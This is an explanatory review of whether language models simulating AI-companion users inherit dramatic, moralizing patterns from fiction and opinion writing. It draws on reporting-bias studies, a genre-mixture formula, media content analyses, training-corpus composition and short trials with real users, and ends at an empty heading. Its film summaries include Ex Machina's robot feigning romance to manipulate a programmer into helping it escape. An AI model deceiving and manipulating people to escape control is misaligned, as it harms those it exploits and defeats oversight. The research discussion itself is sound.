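# Science fiction and opinion writing as the source of language models' expectations about human-AI relationships

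## Why does it matter what language models have read about AI relationships?

An AI companion is a chatbot that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support over repeated conversations. Nobody knows much yet about how years of such use affect a person. Some researchers have started to study this by having language models, the same kind of program that runs the chatbots, play the users. For example, a researcher might ask a model to play 500 people who talk to an AI companion every day for five years, and to report how each of them fares. A current model will produce 500 biographies, with jobs, marriages and some sort of ending for each companion.

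Hardly any of the material for those biographies can come from people who have lived through five years with a chatbot of this kind, because ChatGPT came out only in 2022. Novelists, screenwriters and columnists have been describing attachments between people and machines for much longer. If a model draws on their work instead, a researcher may be measuring the plots of films while believing that the results describe people.

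### Why anyone would simulate the users

The alternative is a longitudinal study, which measures the same people repeatedly. Five years of data take five years to collect, and by the end the companion will no longer be the product people signed up for. *Understanding Opportunities and Risks of Synthetic Relationships* (Ventura and Köbis, 2024) describes three more problems. Researchers do not control commercial chatbots. People who already use companions chose to, so they may differ from everyone else. The user and the AI also keep adapting to each other, which makes it hard to tell which of them changed the other. Ventura and Köbis want researchers to build their own chatbots and adjust them on a randomised schedule, which would give researchers more control but would not shorten the study.

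Experiments that assign people to a chatbot are short. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes five controlled studies; the longest ran twelve weeks and the rest ran three or four. Participants drop out, those who stay know that someone is logging their conversations, and ethics rules limit how long researchers may expose people to a chatbot that might harm them. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) describes existing research as largely one-time surveys, short experiments and retrospective accounts.

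In *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated 432 relationships of 30 days each, with simulated users aged 3 to 29. For each day, a component called the scriptwriter drafts three possible turns of events from a library of templates, and a "director" picks one, which becomes a new branch of a "story tree". Some templates are meant to provoke risky behavior and others supply ordinary days, in a fixed ratio, so the researchers partly chose how much trouble the relationships would contain. They wanted to find weak points in companion products and do not claim that their simulated users represent a population.

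*EmoAgent* (2025) reports a starker case, in which simulated patients talked to chatbots playing characters such as the Joker and a "Possessive Demon" and then took psychological tests. In one of two conversation styles, 34% of the patients scored worse on depression and 92% on delusion. Simulation is useful here because no ethics board would allow this experiment on real patients. But it is unclear how much of the 92% comes from knowledge about delusion and how much from what usually happens in text when a fragile person starts talking to a demon.

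### How a model comes to have expectations

The first and longest stage of training a language model is pretraining. The model gets the beginning of a document from a very large collection of books, news articles, forum threads and other text, and learns to predict what comes next. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares the result to an author who has to model the psychology of many characters, because predicting a text well requires a grasp of what the people in it want and believe. Some of those people are real and some are invented, and training rewards a good guess at the next line in the same way whether it comes from a novel or a case report.

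A base model is a language model that has only been pretrained. It continues documents, so if it is given the opening of a diary, it writes more of the diary. Its textual prior is what its training text leads it to expect about a subject before it gets any evidence about the case at hand.

Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant with a set manner and values. Developers show the model good responses to imitate and reward the responses that people prefer. In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2025) point out that this changes the goal from matching how often things occur in text, as in pretraining, to giving one good answer at a time. If a biased coin lands heads 60% of the time, a model rewarded for correct guesses should guess heads every time, so its answers will contain no tails. The same could happen with the 500 companion users. If 16% of real users went through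 a painful break with their companion, the best single guess about each person would still be "no break", and a model that made the best guess for all 500 would predict no breaks. Wagner and Abend therefore advise prompting the model for explicit probabilities.

A simulator is a language model, base or post-trained, used to predict or act out what people would do, say or feel. Each person it plays is a simulated participant, usually built from a written description. In *Position*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) favor the method for pilot and exploratory work, and their goal is data that a researcher could use as if it came from human subjects. Two of the weaknesses they list bear directly on companionship: training text records what people say online, which differs from what they do, and assistant training can make simulated people unrealistically agreeable. Mitchell and colleagues add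 that simulations tend to drift into unrealistic scenarios as simulated time increases, and that they cannot reveal risks missing from the training data.

### Why text is a poor record of ordinary life

Even a model that had perfectly learned how often events appear in its training text would not have learned how often they happen, because people don't write about events in proportion to their frequency. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared American deaths in 2023 with coverage in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and Fox News. Among the 15 causes compared, heart disease and cancer accounted for 56% of deaths but 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism got more than half of the coverage. The three outlets differed little, despite their different politics. Deaths from heart disease are rarely reported because they are so common, at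 nearly 2,000 a day in the United States.

Text records what is striking and leaves out what is ordinary, so how often something appears in text differs from how often it happens. This is called reporting bias. The term goes back to *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), in which Gordon and Van Durme counted words in about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. People "were late" about fifteen times as often as they "were on time". Plane crashes got more than twice as many mentions as motorcycle crashes, although the United States had 83 plane crashes and 101,474 motorcycle crashes in 2006. Gordon and Van Durme argued that the bias arises because speakers leave out what listeners can work out for themselves and prefer to talk about what interests people.

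They also proposed that the bias varies by genre, since an encyclopedia, a tabloid and a novel each over-report different things. This variation may matter more for AI companions than the general tendency. Any expectations about companionship that a model has learned from text come from several kinds of writing, which tend to differ in how they portray the end of such relationships.

### The forecast as a mixture of genres

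A short formula shows how those habits combine:

P(outcome | prompt) = Σ P(genre | prompt) × P(outcome | genre), summed over all genres

The formula multiplies the probability the model gives to being in each genre by how often the outcome occurs in that genre, then adds up the results.

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie and Liang (2021) proposed that a model infers a hidden property of the whole document from its prompt and predicts accordingly. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) give almost the same formula as the one above for a toy corpus with two sources, Wikipedia and Reddit, and note that a few Reddit-like sentences could put a model into a "Reddit mode". The second factor in their formula depends on the prompt as well as the source. The simpler formula here gives each genre one fixed rate, which is enough to show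 the mechanism. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) fitted a model of this general family to a chatbot's answers to personality questions, and its predictions for held-out data correlated with the real answers at 0.98. Their hidden categories were personas, not genres, so the result supports the form of the equation more than its use here.

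The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose a model was trained on stories, opinion pieces and first-hand reports about AI companions. The outcome of interest is a rupture, meaning a painful end to the relationship. The first prompt reads like a film premise, and the second like a survey intake form.

| Genre | Rupture rate in the genre | Weight, first prompt | Contribution | Weight, second prompt | Contribution |
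|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 80% | 70% | 56 points | 5% | 4 points |
| Opinion | 60% | 20% | 12 points | 5% | 3 points |
| First-hand reports | 10% | 10% | 1 point | 90% | 9 points |
| Forecast | | | **69%** | | **16%** |

Changing only the genre cues in the prompt, with the same model and training text, lowers the forecast from 69% to 16%. A researcher who ran only the first prompt would report the alarming 69% figure.

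The mix of texts also affects the forecast, even with a good prompt. Under the second prompt, stories and opinion have a combined weight of only 10%, yet they contribute 7 of the forecast's 16 percentage points. The first-hand rate of 10% may also be too high, because people who post about their companion presumably have something notable to report. Changing the weights cannot bring the forecast below the lowest rate in the table, and if every genre's rate is too high, the true rate may be lower than that.

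In a long simulation, one early crisis can shift all the later forecasts, because the weights in the formula depend on everything in the context and the model itself wrote most of that context. Suppose the model works through the 500 people one after another in a single transcript, starting from the second prompt, and the first person's story ends in a rupture. By Bayes' rule, the weight on stories rises from 5% to 25% (4 of the 16 points), the weight on opinion goes to about 19%, and the weight on first-hand reports drops to 56%. The forecast for the second person is now 37%. It would have been 12% if the first person had stayed content.

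*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) gives some reason to think genre cues have this sort of power. In that study, each document's web address came before its text during pretraining, and putting a suitable address, real or made up, before a prompt could then steer the model. Ordinary models get no such labels and have to infer the source from wording. Anthis and colleagues warn that a participant description that states an ethnicity may lead a model to draw on blog posts about race as well as text by people of that group. "A lonely man who falls in love with his AI" carries a similar risk, since it could be the first line of a synopsis.

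### Three claims that need separate evidence

The worry is that simulations of AI companionship will be too dramatic, with more crises, ruptures and transformations than occur among real people, or moralistic, with events arranged to teach a lesson. This worry rests on three claims, any of which could be false even if the other two are true.

One assumption is that the written record is skewed. Gordon and Van Durme give a general reason to expect this, but the 70/20/10 split above is made up, and someone has to look at what people have written about lasting human-AI relationships. The record is also skewed only if it differs from real life. If real users suffer ruptures about as often as characters in fiction do, the stories are accurate. Only studies of real users can settle that.

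The general evidence that models absorb the skew is mixed. *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (Shwartz and Choi, 2020) compared how often people do various things with the scores three early models gave those actions. All three models were further from reality than raw word counts were, mostly because they overrated rare events. Asked what happened after a man turned on a faucet, one version of GPT-2 produced running water in some attempts and sprayed blood in another. The source of the training text also seemed to matter. A model trained partly on Wikipedia, which has many biographies of dead people, overrated dying, while one trained on the web overrated getting murdered or arrested.

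Those models are now old. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, tested much larger ones on the typical colors of objects and concluded that size can overcome some reporting bias. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, found the opposite for models that handle images and text. Captions seldom mention counts, positions, what is absent or what comes before and after, and more data, bigger models and more languages did not make up for these omissions. Asking annotators to write down what they would normally leave unsaid did help.

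The two findings are compatible if it matters whether something is rarely written down or never written down. Someone has written that bananas are yellow, and a large model can learn it. An uneventful fourth year of a relationship with a chatbot seems more like the things nobody writes down, though neither team tested this.

The last claim, that the skew reaches simulations, does not follow from the second. Post-training, the wording of the prompt and, in systems like that of Shen and colleagues, a hand-written library of events also shape the 500 biographies. Any of these could shrink the skew or enlarge it. Assistant training might replace doomed romances with uniformly sensible lives, which would be a different distortion but just as inaccurate. A base model's tendency toward drama is therefore weak evidence about what a finished simulator will do, and testing for the skew requires comparing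 the simulator's own output with what happened to comparable people.

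## What have language models read about lasting human-AI relationships?

In the autumn of 2014, twenty-three coders reviewed 710 stories, films, articles and videos in which a person has a romantic or sexual relationship with a robot, the oldest from 1927. The results, which Döring and Poeschl (2019) published in *Love and Sex with Robots*, describe the kind of material already in circulation when the first companion apps appeared.

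Fiction made up 52% of the items: 270 fan fiction stories, 50 comics and manga, and 50 films and television series. The others were 290 newspaper and magazine articles and 50 informational YouTube videos. For the main relationship in each item, the coders recorded 32 variables, nearly all of them yes-or-no questions such as whether the robot has free will or whether the couple live together.

| Characteristic | Fiction | Non-fiction |
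|---|---|---|
| Robot has free will | 70% | 8% |
| Robot has feelings | 68% | 9% |
| Robot shows feelings | 80% | 44% |
| Robot can have sex | 50% | 80% |
| Casual sexual relationship | 32% | 61% |
| Sex work | 10% | 33% |
| Committed love relationship | 37% | 32% |
| Living together | 35% | 23% |
| Engagement or marriage | 11% | 24% |
| Having children together | 10% | 2% |

Journalists and storytellers differ most on the machine's mind. Journalists often described robots that show feelings but seldom robots that have them, while most storytellers gave their robots both. This matters for plots, because a partner with free will can lie, refuse or leave. If a simulator draws on fiction, its companions may have motives of their own, and behaving like a product would be out of character for them.

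Engagement and marriage came up twice as often in non-fiction (24%) as in fiction, even though hardly anyone had a love robot in 2014. Döring and Poeschl attribute this to journalists quoting well-known advocates such as David Levy, who predicted that people would marry robots by 2050. The 24% therefore consists largely of forecasts. Most of the non-fiction was about products and predictions, and we can't learn much from it or from the fiction about how real couples lived.

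### The lonely man and his robot

Döring and Poeschl found that the typical human partner in non-fiction is an adult, more likely a man, who owns the robot and has mental health problems and poor social skills. The typical partner in fiction is much the same, but may be a teenager and may have built the robot.

This description comes from a cluster analysis, which groups traits that tend to occur together, so a trait can belong to the "typical" partner even if most items lack it. Only 18% of the items in each column described the human as having mental health problems, and 13% of non-fiction and 7% of fiction described poor social skills. The coders' agreement on both traits was also low. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when coders agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree, was 0.28 for mental health problems and 0.19 for poor social skills. Women were the human partner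 in 43% of the fiction. The cliché of the lonely, damaged man is present in the material, but the percentages do not show that it dominates.

Döring and Poeschl set a quota of at least 50 items for each type of media and took more where they found plenty, so the overall split of 52% to 48% reflects their search rather than how common each genre is. The quotas also affect what is in each column. Fan fiction makes up 73% of the fiction, and articles make up 85% of the non-fiction, so "fiction" in the table mostly means what amateurs post online, and Hollywood has little weight. That is almost an advantage for studying what language models have read, because the researchers accepted only English-language material that was free online, and a web crawler collects much the same.

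Two other limits are more serious. All the partners are robots, usually with humanlike bodies, whereas an AI companion is normally text or a voice on a phone. Döring and Poeschl also did not code how the relationships ended or what kept them going, and they ask for later studies of how such relationships form and last. Their data therefore cannot show the share of stories in which the relationship breaks down, which is the number most needed to forecast ruptures.

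### From Pygmalion to *Her*

The best-known stories at least show what kind of ending writers have liked. In Ovid's *Metamorphoses*, finished around 8 CE, the sculptor Pygmalion is disgusted with the women around him and carves one out of ivory. He falls in love with the statue, brings it gifts and prays to Venus for a wife like it. Venus brings the statue to life, the two marry, and they have a child nine months later. Ovid then moves on to the next generation without describing the marriage, which is the part a longitudinal study would measure.

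Later writers kept the man and the artificial woman but gave them worse endings. In E. T. A. Hoffmann's *The Sandman* (1816), a student falls for a girl named Olimpia, goes mad when he sees two men pull her apart and discovers she is an automaton, and later jumps from a tower. In *Metropolis*, a robot woman's dancing drives upper-class men to duels, murder and suicide. In *Ex Machina* (2014), the robot Ava shows romantic interest in a young programmer so that he will help her escape from the laboratory, then leaves him locked inside. In *Her* (2013), which is much gentler, a lonely man named Theodore falls in love with Samantha, an operating system with a voice, and learns that she loves more than 600 other people. In the end she leaves with the other operating systems. The basic plot is so familiar that the literary scholar Nina Beguš could use it as a prompt in an experiment on human and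 machine storytelling.

These works were chosen because they are famous, so they can illustrate a plot but not show how often writers use it. More generally, fiction is likely to contain few uneventful relationships, because a plot needs a change that matters to somebody. Suppose a woman talks to an AI companion for twenty minutes after dinner, every day for four years, and most evenings are much alike. A novelist could use the first evening, the evening her husband finds out, or the evening the company switches off the server, and could cover all the others in a sentence.

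That kind of compression affects what a model learns, because pretraining works through text word by word. If a novelist covers the quiet years in three words and the crisis in a chapter, the model gets three words of practice at predicting contentment and several thousand at predicting trouble. This would happen even in a novel whose characters are happy nearly all the time, so counting happy and unhappy endings would miss part of the skew.

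Some fiction depicts long, calm relationships between humans and AIs. In Isaac Asimov's *Forward the Foundation* (1993), the mathematician Hari Seldon is married for 28 years to Dors, a humanoid robot originally assigned to protect him. Asimov doesn't need conflict in the marriage because most of the novel is about Seldon's science and the decline of an empire. In Lester del Rey's short story "Helen O'Loy" (1938), a man marries a robot housekeeper and they grow old together happily, which the story covers in a few paragraphs.

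Both writers slow the story down at the end of the relationship. Dors, dying, tells her husband that he made her feel human. After her own husband dies, Helen asks a friend to destroy her so that she can share his grave. Neither relationship suffers a rupture, so a researcher who counted only ruptures would record no event in either story. Both endings are still dramatic, and Dors's last words come close to an uplifting moral. A simulator that had learned from stories like these might predict stable relationships and still give far too many of them a moving last scene.

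### How journalists write about companions

News may not correct this picture, because although reporters write about actual people, they choose them based on what happened to them. Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026), in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, collected 71 articles from September 2025 to January 2026, each about a case in which someone had a psychiatric crisis after using a chatbot. The articles described the chatbot as a companion or friend in 39 cases and as a romantic or sexual partner in 12.

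Two coders rated 41% of the headlines as alarmist, 14% as expressing concern and 11% as moral panic, so 66% carried some form of warning. Another 23% were neutral and 11% informational. There was no category for hope, and few headlines would have fit one, because the search terms included "suicide", "psychosis" and "delusion". The figures therefore describe press coverage of chatbot tragedies, not coverage of companions generally. They also include few opinion columns, since a column qualified only if it discussed a particular case.

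What the articles did with their cases may be more informative than the headlines. Where the coders could identify a main cause in the article, it was the behavior of the AI system in 45 of 61 articles. Only 4 of the 71 noted any alternative explanation, and just one relied mainly on police or medical records. Calls for regulation appeared in 51 of the 60 articles with data on the point. Many of these articles thus had a victim, a culprit and a remedy, which is what moralization means in practice, whether or not the reporters had the facts right. (Most were careful about wording. "Alleged" was the most common causal term.)

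Lawsuits help explain the pattern, because contented users don't file them. Chung and colleagues point out that litigation gives journalists a structured story, identifiable parties and documents to quote. Of the 45 articles with information on legal action, 42 mentioned a suit.

Reporters also cover the same events repeatedly. The 71 articles, a small sample, describe only 36 cases. Developers usually remove duplicate pages from training data, but two reporters' articles about the same death are different pages, so both stay in. A model that learned frequencies from such pages would count the case twice.

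Coverage of AI in general is less uniform. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) analyzed 5,846 articles from popular English-language news sites in the year around ChatGPT's launch. Attention to AI rose tenfold in the six months after it, and articles linked AI more closely with danger. *Framing artificial intelligence in Chilean digital press* found that coverage in Chile instead moved "from concern to optimism". *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) reports that three large American dailies took a cautious tone but wrote more about everyday uses than about speculative futures. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) summarizes an analysis of Chinese state-aligned media that found national pride and optimism and almost no mention of risk.

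None of these four studies is about companions, but together they make it unsafe to assume that the press as a whole warns about AI and that a model trained on it must have learned to warn. The language of the prompt could also matter, since a simulation in Chinese may draw on more positive coverage than one in English.

Some articles about AI companions are matter-of-fact. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) presents the apps as a new kind of connection for people who find human company exhausting, unavailable or risky. It cites a survey of Americans and Britons in which nearly 80% of those aged 18 to 34 had some experience with chatbots for companionship. Fewer than 10% of those aged 25 to 34 felt an emotional bond with one, and the share was no higher in any other age group. Most people who try chatbots for companionship apparently don't get attached, but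 few publications would want an article about someone who tried one and lost interest.

Commentators also borrow from the films. Religion Unplugged's *AI Companions Can Give Support, But Distort What A Relationship Really Is* opens with the plot of *Her* and uses Theodore's discovery about the 600 others to introduce a warning. Tremayne-Pengelly's *MIT study finds chatbot love is real and it's often unintentional* opens with the same film, though it reports on a study of real users. Two articles show that journalists do this, but not how often. Each time they do, a film plot enters the training data as part of an article. Reviews, fan discussions and encyclopedia summaries also add film plots, so there is more text about fictional relationships than there is fiction.

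### How much of the web is fiction or opinion

A skewed genre matters less if there is little of it. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) is the best starting point for measuring how much there is. The researchers took a cleaned collection of web pages containing 200 billion tokens (the words and word fragments that models process) and sorted it by topic and by format, with 24 categories for each. A large language model labeled a sample of pages, and the researchers used those labels to train much smaller models to label the rest. They call the system WebOrganizer.

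They also checked the effect of filtering the pages for quality, which developers commonly do before training. The FineWeb-Edu filter scores pages by educational value, and the DCLM-fasttext filter favors pages that resemble a reference collection consisting mostly of conversations with GPT-4. The table shows the most relevant formats as percentages of all tokens.

| Format | Before quality filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
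|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| Nonfiction writing (essays, editorials, profiles, memoirs) | 6.6% | 13.7% | 11.0% |
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Comment sections and forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% |
| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |

Creative writing (stories, chapters of novels, poems and song lyrics) makes up less than 2% of the unfiltered web text. Blogs and forums, where people might describe their own lives, make up 31.2%.

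The FineWeb-Edu filter reduces creative writing by about a third and doubles essays and editorials, while DCLM-fasttext nearly triples creative writing. Each filter raises the ratio of fiction and professional nonfiction to blogs and forums. Before filtering, there are 27 tokens of fiction and professional nonfiction for every 100 tokens of blogs and forums, compared with 73 after FineWeb-Edu and 43 after DCLM-fasttext. Two companies could therefore start from the same crawl and train models on quite different amounts of storytelling.

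The FineWeb-Edu filter also cuts the share of text about social life, which includes family, friends and relationships, from 4.8% to 1.3%, and the share about entertainment from 8.1% to 1.6%. It therefore removes much of the discussion of ordinary relationships and of films. DCLM-fasttext leaves both shares roughly unchanged.

These shares cover all text on the web, but the question is about one rare subject. Blogs and forums contain about 16 times as much text as creative writing. If fiction writers write about lasting human-machine bonds 16 times as often, per word, as bloggers and forum users do, then fiction and first-hand writing contribute equal amounts of text on the subject. Above that ratio, fiction contributes more. After DCLM-fasttext filtering, the amounts are equal at a ratio of 7.

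A ratio of 16 looks easy to reach in older text, because robots in love were a stock theme of science fiction when hardly anyone had an AI companion to blog about. The text that Wettig and colleagues sorted comes from pages that Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives the web, collected before 2023, so it lacks nearly all the forum threads and news stories about today's companions.

Some of the format labels also fit the question badly. Editorials share a category with memoirs, and WebOrganizer defines a personal blog as relating "personal experiences and opinions", the two things one would want to separate. The classifiers also make mistakes. On pages where the large model was confident, the small one gave the same format label about 92% of the time overall, and about 80% of the time in the worst category. Because creative writing is such a small category, wrongly labeling just 1% of the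 other text as creative would account for half of the 1.9%.

### Books, forums and private chats

A web crawl misses most books, so developers have added them separately. BookCorpus, which OpenAI used to train its first GPT model, contained 11,038 free books by unpublished authors. Zhu and colleagues, who introduced it in 2015, counted 2,865 romances and 786 science fiction titles. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave two collections of books 16% of the training mix. If half of that was fiction, stories made up about 10% of GPT-3's training mix, instead of the 2% the web figures suggest.

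More recent models have probably seen far more books. In June 2025 a US federal judge found that Anthropic had downloaded over seven million pirated copies of books and had also bought and scanned millions of printed ones. The ruling has no breakdown by genre, and even a breakdown would not identify the books in which a person and a machine stay together for years.

First-hand writing about AI companions is recent and seems small by comparison. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) examines a Reddit community of more than 27,000 members who discuss their AI partners. For *Technically Love*, Chang and Huh-Yoo (2026) collected 3,292 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2025 in which people disclosed a romance with an AI. If the posts average 200 words, which is a guess, they total about 660,000 words, or roughly seven novels. The selection favored precision over completeness, so the true total is larger, perhaps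 much larger, and comments and other sites would add to it.

Chang and Huh-Yoo found that forum discussion shifted over the years from happy intimacy toward technical problems, company rules and consequences in real life. Wang, Pang and Hui (2025), in *‘My Dataset of Love’*, found that posts about AI romance on Chinese social media were generally neutral in tone but varied widely. They also studied one woman who had kept up a relationship for three years with an AI she made herself. Such long accounts are valuable because a typical post describes one moment, and someone who announces an engagement to a chatbot may never tell the forum how things stood a year later.

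The forums are tiny compared with the conversations themselves. *My Boyfriend is AI* cites an estimate that Character.AI, a service on which people chat with invented characters, handles 20,000 requests per second, or about 1.7 billion a day. Semafor's *ChatGPT* reports that users of a smaller site, Janitor AI, started 2.1 million conversations with its Valentine's Day bots within days of their release. Ordinary use takes place in chats like these, almost none of which become web pages. A company that trains on its own users' chats has a much fuller record of daily companionship than any web crawler can collect, although many of those chats are role-play and would add another kind of fiction.

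Companies that sell AI companions advertise friends and partners who remember everything and are always there. This marketing is neither fiction nor opinion in the usual sense, and the companies have no interest in portraying a breakup. Product pages make up 11.5% of the unfiltered web text, but both quality filters remove most of them, so marketing's positive influence may be weaker in a finished model than it is on the web.

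### Do fiction and opinion dominate?

In language models' training data, most text from before 2023 about lasting human-AI relationships is probably science fiction or opinion writing. Döring and Poeschl noted that very few people had any experience of intimacy with robots, so nearly everyone else who wrote about it had to invent, predict or judge. Users of early companion apps did post about them, but only for a few years. This conclusion is inferred from who could have written from experience, and nobody has confirmed it by counting the texts.

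The answer is unclear for text about AI companions written since then. Forums and news coverage have both grown quickly. Some of the news is neutral, and much of the forum writing is first-hand. True stories could plausibly already outnumber invented ones in a crawl from 2026, at least for relationships with chatbots rather than robots.

Few chatbot users have written about a relationship with an AI that lasted for years, while a single story can cover a whole marriage. Fiction therefore probably still provides most of the accounts that run from beginning to end, and a model asked to simulate five years of companionship has to produce that kind of account. Opinion writers seldom follow anyone for so long, so their influence is more likely to show in the lessons a simulation draws than in its events.

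A genre also doesn't have to dominate for the worry to hold. Even one with little weight can noticeably shift a forecast if it depicts an outcome at an extreme enough rate, or if the prompt resembles writing in that genre.

### How a count could settle it

Anyone with an open training corpus could replace these guesses with numbers. Wettig and colleagues have released their labeled corpus and classifiers, which would be enough for the years before 2023. Sorting a recent crawl the same way would show what has changed since ChatGPT.

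The first difficulty is finding the relevant pages. Suppose that pages average 1,000 tokens and that 1 in 100,000 deals with a lasting bond between a person and a machine. Both figures are guesses. The corpus would then have 200 million pages, 2,000 of them relevant. A classifier that wrongly accepted only 1% of the other pages would return about 2 million false hits. The search therefore has to start with narrower terms, such as the names of companion products, words like "android" near words like "marriage", and the titles and characters of known stories. A language model could then check each hit. A search on this scale is feasible, since researchers have already filtered text about AI out of a pretraining corpus for a different purpose.

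A keyword search will miss a short story that only ever calls the machine Anna. Adding a second search that works differently, such as by similarity of meaning, gives a rough estimate of how many relevant pages are missing. If the keyword search finds 1,000 relevant pages, the second finds 800, and 600 appear in both, then the keyword search found 75% of the second search's pages. If it also found 75% of all relevant pages, the total is about 1,330. This estimate is too low if both searches tend to miss the same kind of page, as they may with understated fiction.

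Human coders would next label a random sample of the relevant pages by genre, separating stories, retellings of stories, opinion, news, first-hand accounts, marketing and research. About 400 pages are enough to estimate any one genre's share to within 5 percentage points. The coders could borrow themes for news articles from *Media frames, AI romantic relationships, and the perspectives of people in relationships*, which compares news themes with the views of people who have such relationships. They would probably need a long pilot, because Döring and Poeschl's coders reached a kappa of only 0.41 on whether a relationship was committed and 0.17 on whether it was a casual romance.

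The coders would also record how long each relationship lasts and its status when the text ends. The options must include "still going", because nearly every story has an ending, while a forum post usually describes a relationship that continues after the post. If the coders counted only relationships that were over, they would find far too many ruptures among forum users and wrongly conclude that real relationships resemble fictional ones.

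The results depend on whether researchers count documents or tokens. A novel and a forum post are one document each, but the novel may be 500 times as long, and a model trains on all of it. Researchers would have to report both shares, before and after each quality filter. Companies that keep their training data secret could run the same count privately and publish only the percentages.

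## What happens to people who keep an AI companion for months or years?

Counting texts would show how language models' training data portrays life with an AI companion. Checking whether that portrayal gives models false expectations requires comparing it with what happens to real users, and the strongest evidence about them covers only a few weeks.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 adults either to chat with Replika, a popular companion app, or to play word games such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The 155 who finished did their task on 6.6 days a week on average, which the researchers checked against time-stamped screenshots. At the end, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in social health (how satisfied people are with their relationships and whether they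 feel they belong) or in how they thought the task had affected their interactions with friends and family.

The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks, by about half a point on a five-point scale, but the difference had gone by day 21. Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike also thought it had helped their relationships more, with a correlation of 0.71 on the last day. However, their social health scores were not significantly related to how humanlike they found it. People may therefore report a bigger effect from a companion than would show up in a questionnaire about their social lives.

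With about 78 people in each group, the trial was likely to detect a difference between the groups only if it was roughly 0.45 standard deviations or more. (A standard deviation measures how much people ordinarily differ from one another.) The trial could also easily have missed rare harms. If 1% of users came to serious harm within three weeks, a group of 78 would have a 46% chance of containing none of them.

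### Other trials of a few weeks

Several teams have run studies of about the same length. In the largest, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues at OpenAI and MIT had participants talk to ChatGPT every day by text or voice. Chandra and colleagues (2025) asked people to talk to a general-purpose chatbot about their feelings and relationships. Croes and Antheunis (2021) had people get to know Mitsuku, a social chatbot that predates ChatGPT. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), Hwang, Li and colleagues recruited people who already had an AI companion and gave them a new bot to talk to once a week.

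| Study | People | Length | Compared with | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | 21 days, 10 minutes a day | Word games | No significant difference in loneliness or social health |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 28 days, 5 minutes a day | No group without a chatbot | Slightly less loneliness and slightly less time with other people (coefficient −0.02) |
| Chandra and colleagues | 149 | 5 weeks, 10 minutes a day | Usual use of AI and the internet | More attachment to the chatbot, no more dependence on it |
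| Croes and Antheunis | 118 | 3 weeks, seven 5-minute chats | No comparison group | Liking for the chatbot and self-disclosure fell |
| Hwang and colleagues | 110 | 4 weekly chats | Participants' own companions | Views of the new bot moved away from views of their own, then closer |

The changes are mostly small and not all in the same direction. Fang's participants saw slightly less of other people, while Chandra's came to like company more over the weeks. Everyone in the Fang study used ChatGPT, so their loneliness may only have followed a trend in the wider population. Those who talked to it for longer tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, but these links were weak, with coefficients no larger than 0.06. Participants chose how long to talk, so lonely people may simply have talked more.

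Comparisons with other ways of spending the time are more informative. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes experiments in which a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another trial, texting a randomly chosen fellow participant every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot, although the human pairs had first met briefly in person. In a six-week study, college students with a wellness-oriented companion reported better well-being than students without one.

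### Does the interest last?

Guingrich and Graziano contacted their participants again four weeks after the trial and its payments had ended. Of the 65 Replika users who replied, 14 had kept using the app after the trial and 6 were still using it, so about nine in ten had stopped. Of the 65 word-game players, 40 had kept playing after the trial and 26 were still playing.

Croes and Antheunis found a similar loss of interest in Mitsuku, a chatbot that participants did not regard as a friend after three weeks. But Mitsuku worked largely from hand-written rules, and today's chatbots are much better at holding a conversation.

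People who already have a companion may react differently. The new bot in Hwang's study was GPT-4.1 with a short instruction to act as a companion. Participants rated it every week on 22 scales, and the researchers compared these ratings with earlier ratings of the participants' own companions. In the second week, the gap between the new bot and the participants' own companions widened on 16 scales. It began to close from the third week, and Hwang and colleagues concluded that a month of weekly chats can be enough to produce a relationship like the one people have with their own companion.

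That conclusion goes a little beyond the data. In week 4 the ratings still differed significantly on nine scales. On the scale for how special and irreplaceable the companion felt, the participants' own companions scored 0.81 points higher out of seven, compared with 0.92 in the first week. The prediction that most gaps would close after a few more chats comes from extending a curve past the observed weeks. Also, 26 of the 110 participants had dropped out by week 4. If they were the ones who liked the bot least, their departure would have made the later ratings more favorable.

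Skjuve and colleagues spent twelve weeks following 28 people who had recently started using Replika by choice. Their relationships with it formed gradually, much as friendships do. Ventura and Köbis note that the participants' experiences differed widely.

Most people who get an AI companion from a researcher lose interest, but many who sought one out do not. A simulated participant described as someone "who has used an AI companion for five years" belongs to the second group, so the reassuring results from randomized trials may not apply to them.

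### The longest follow-up so far

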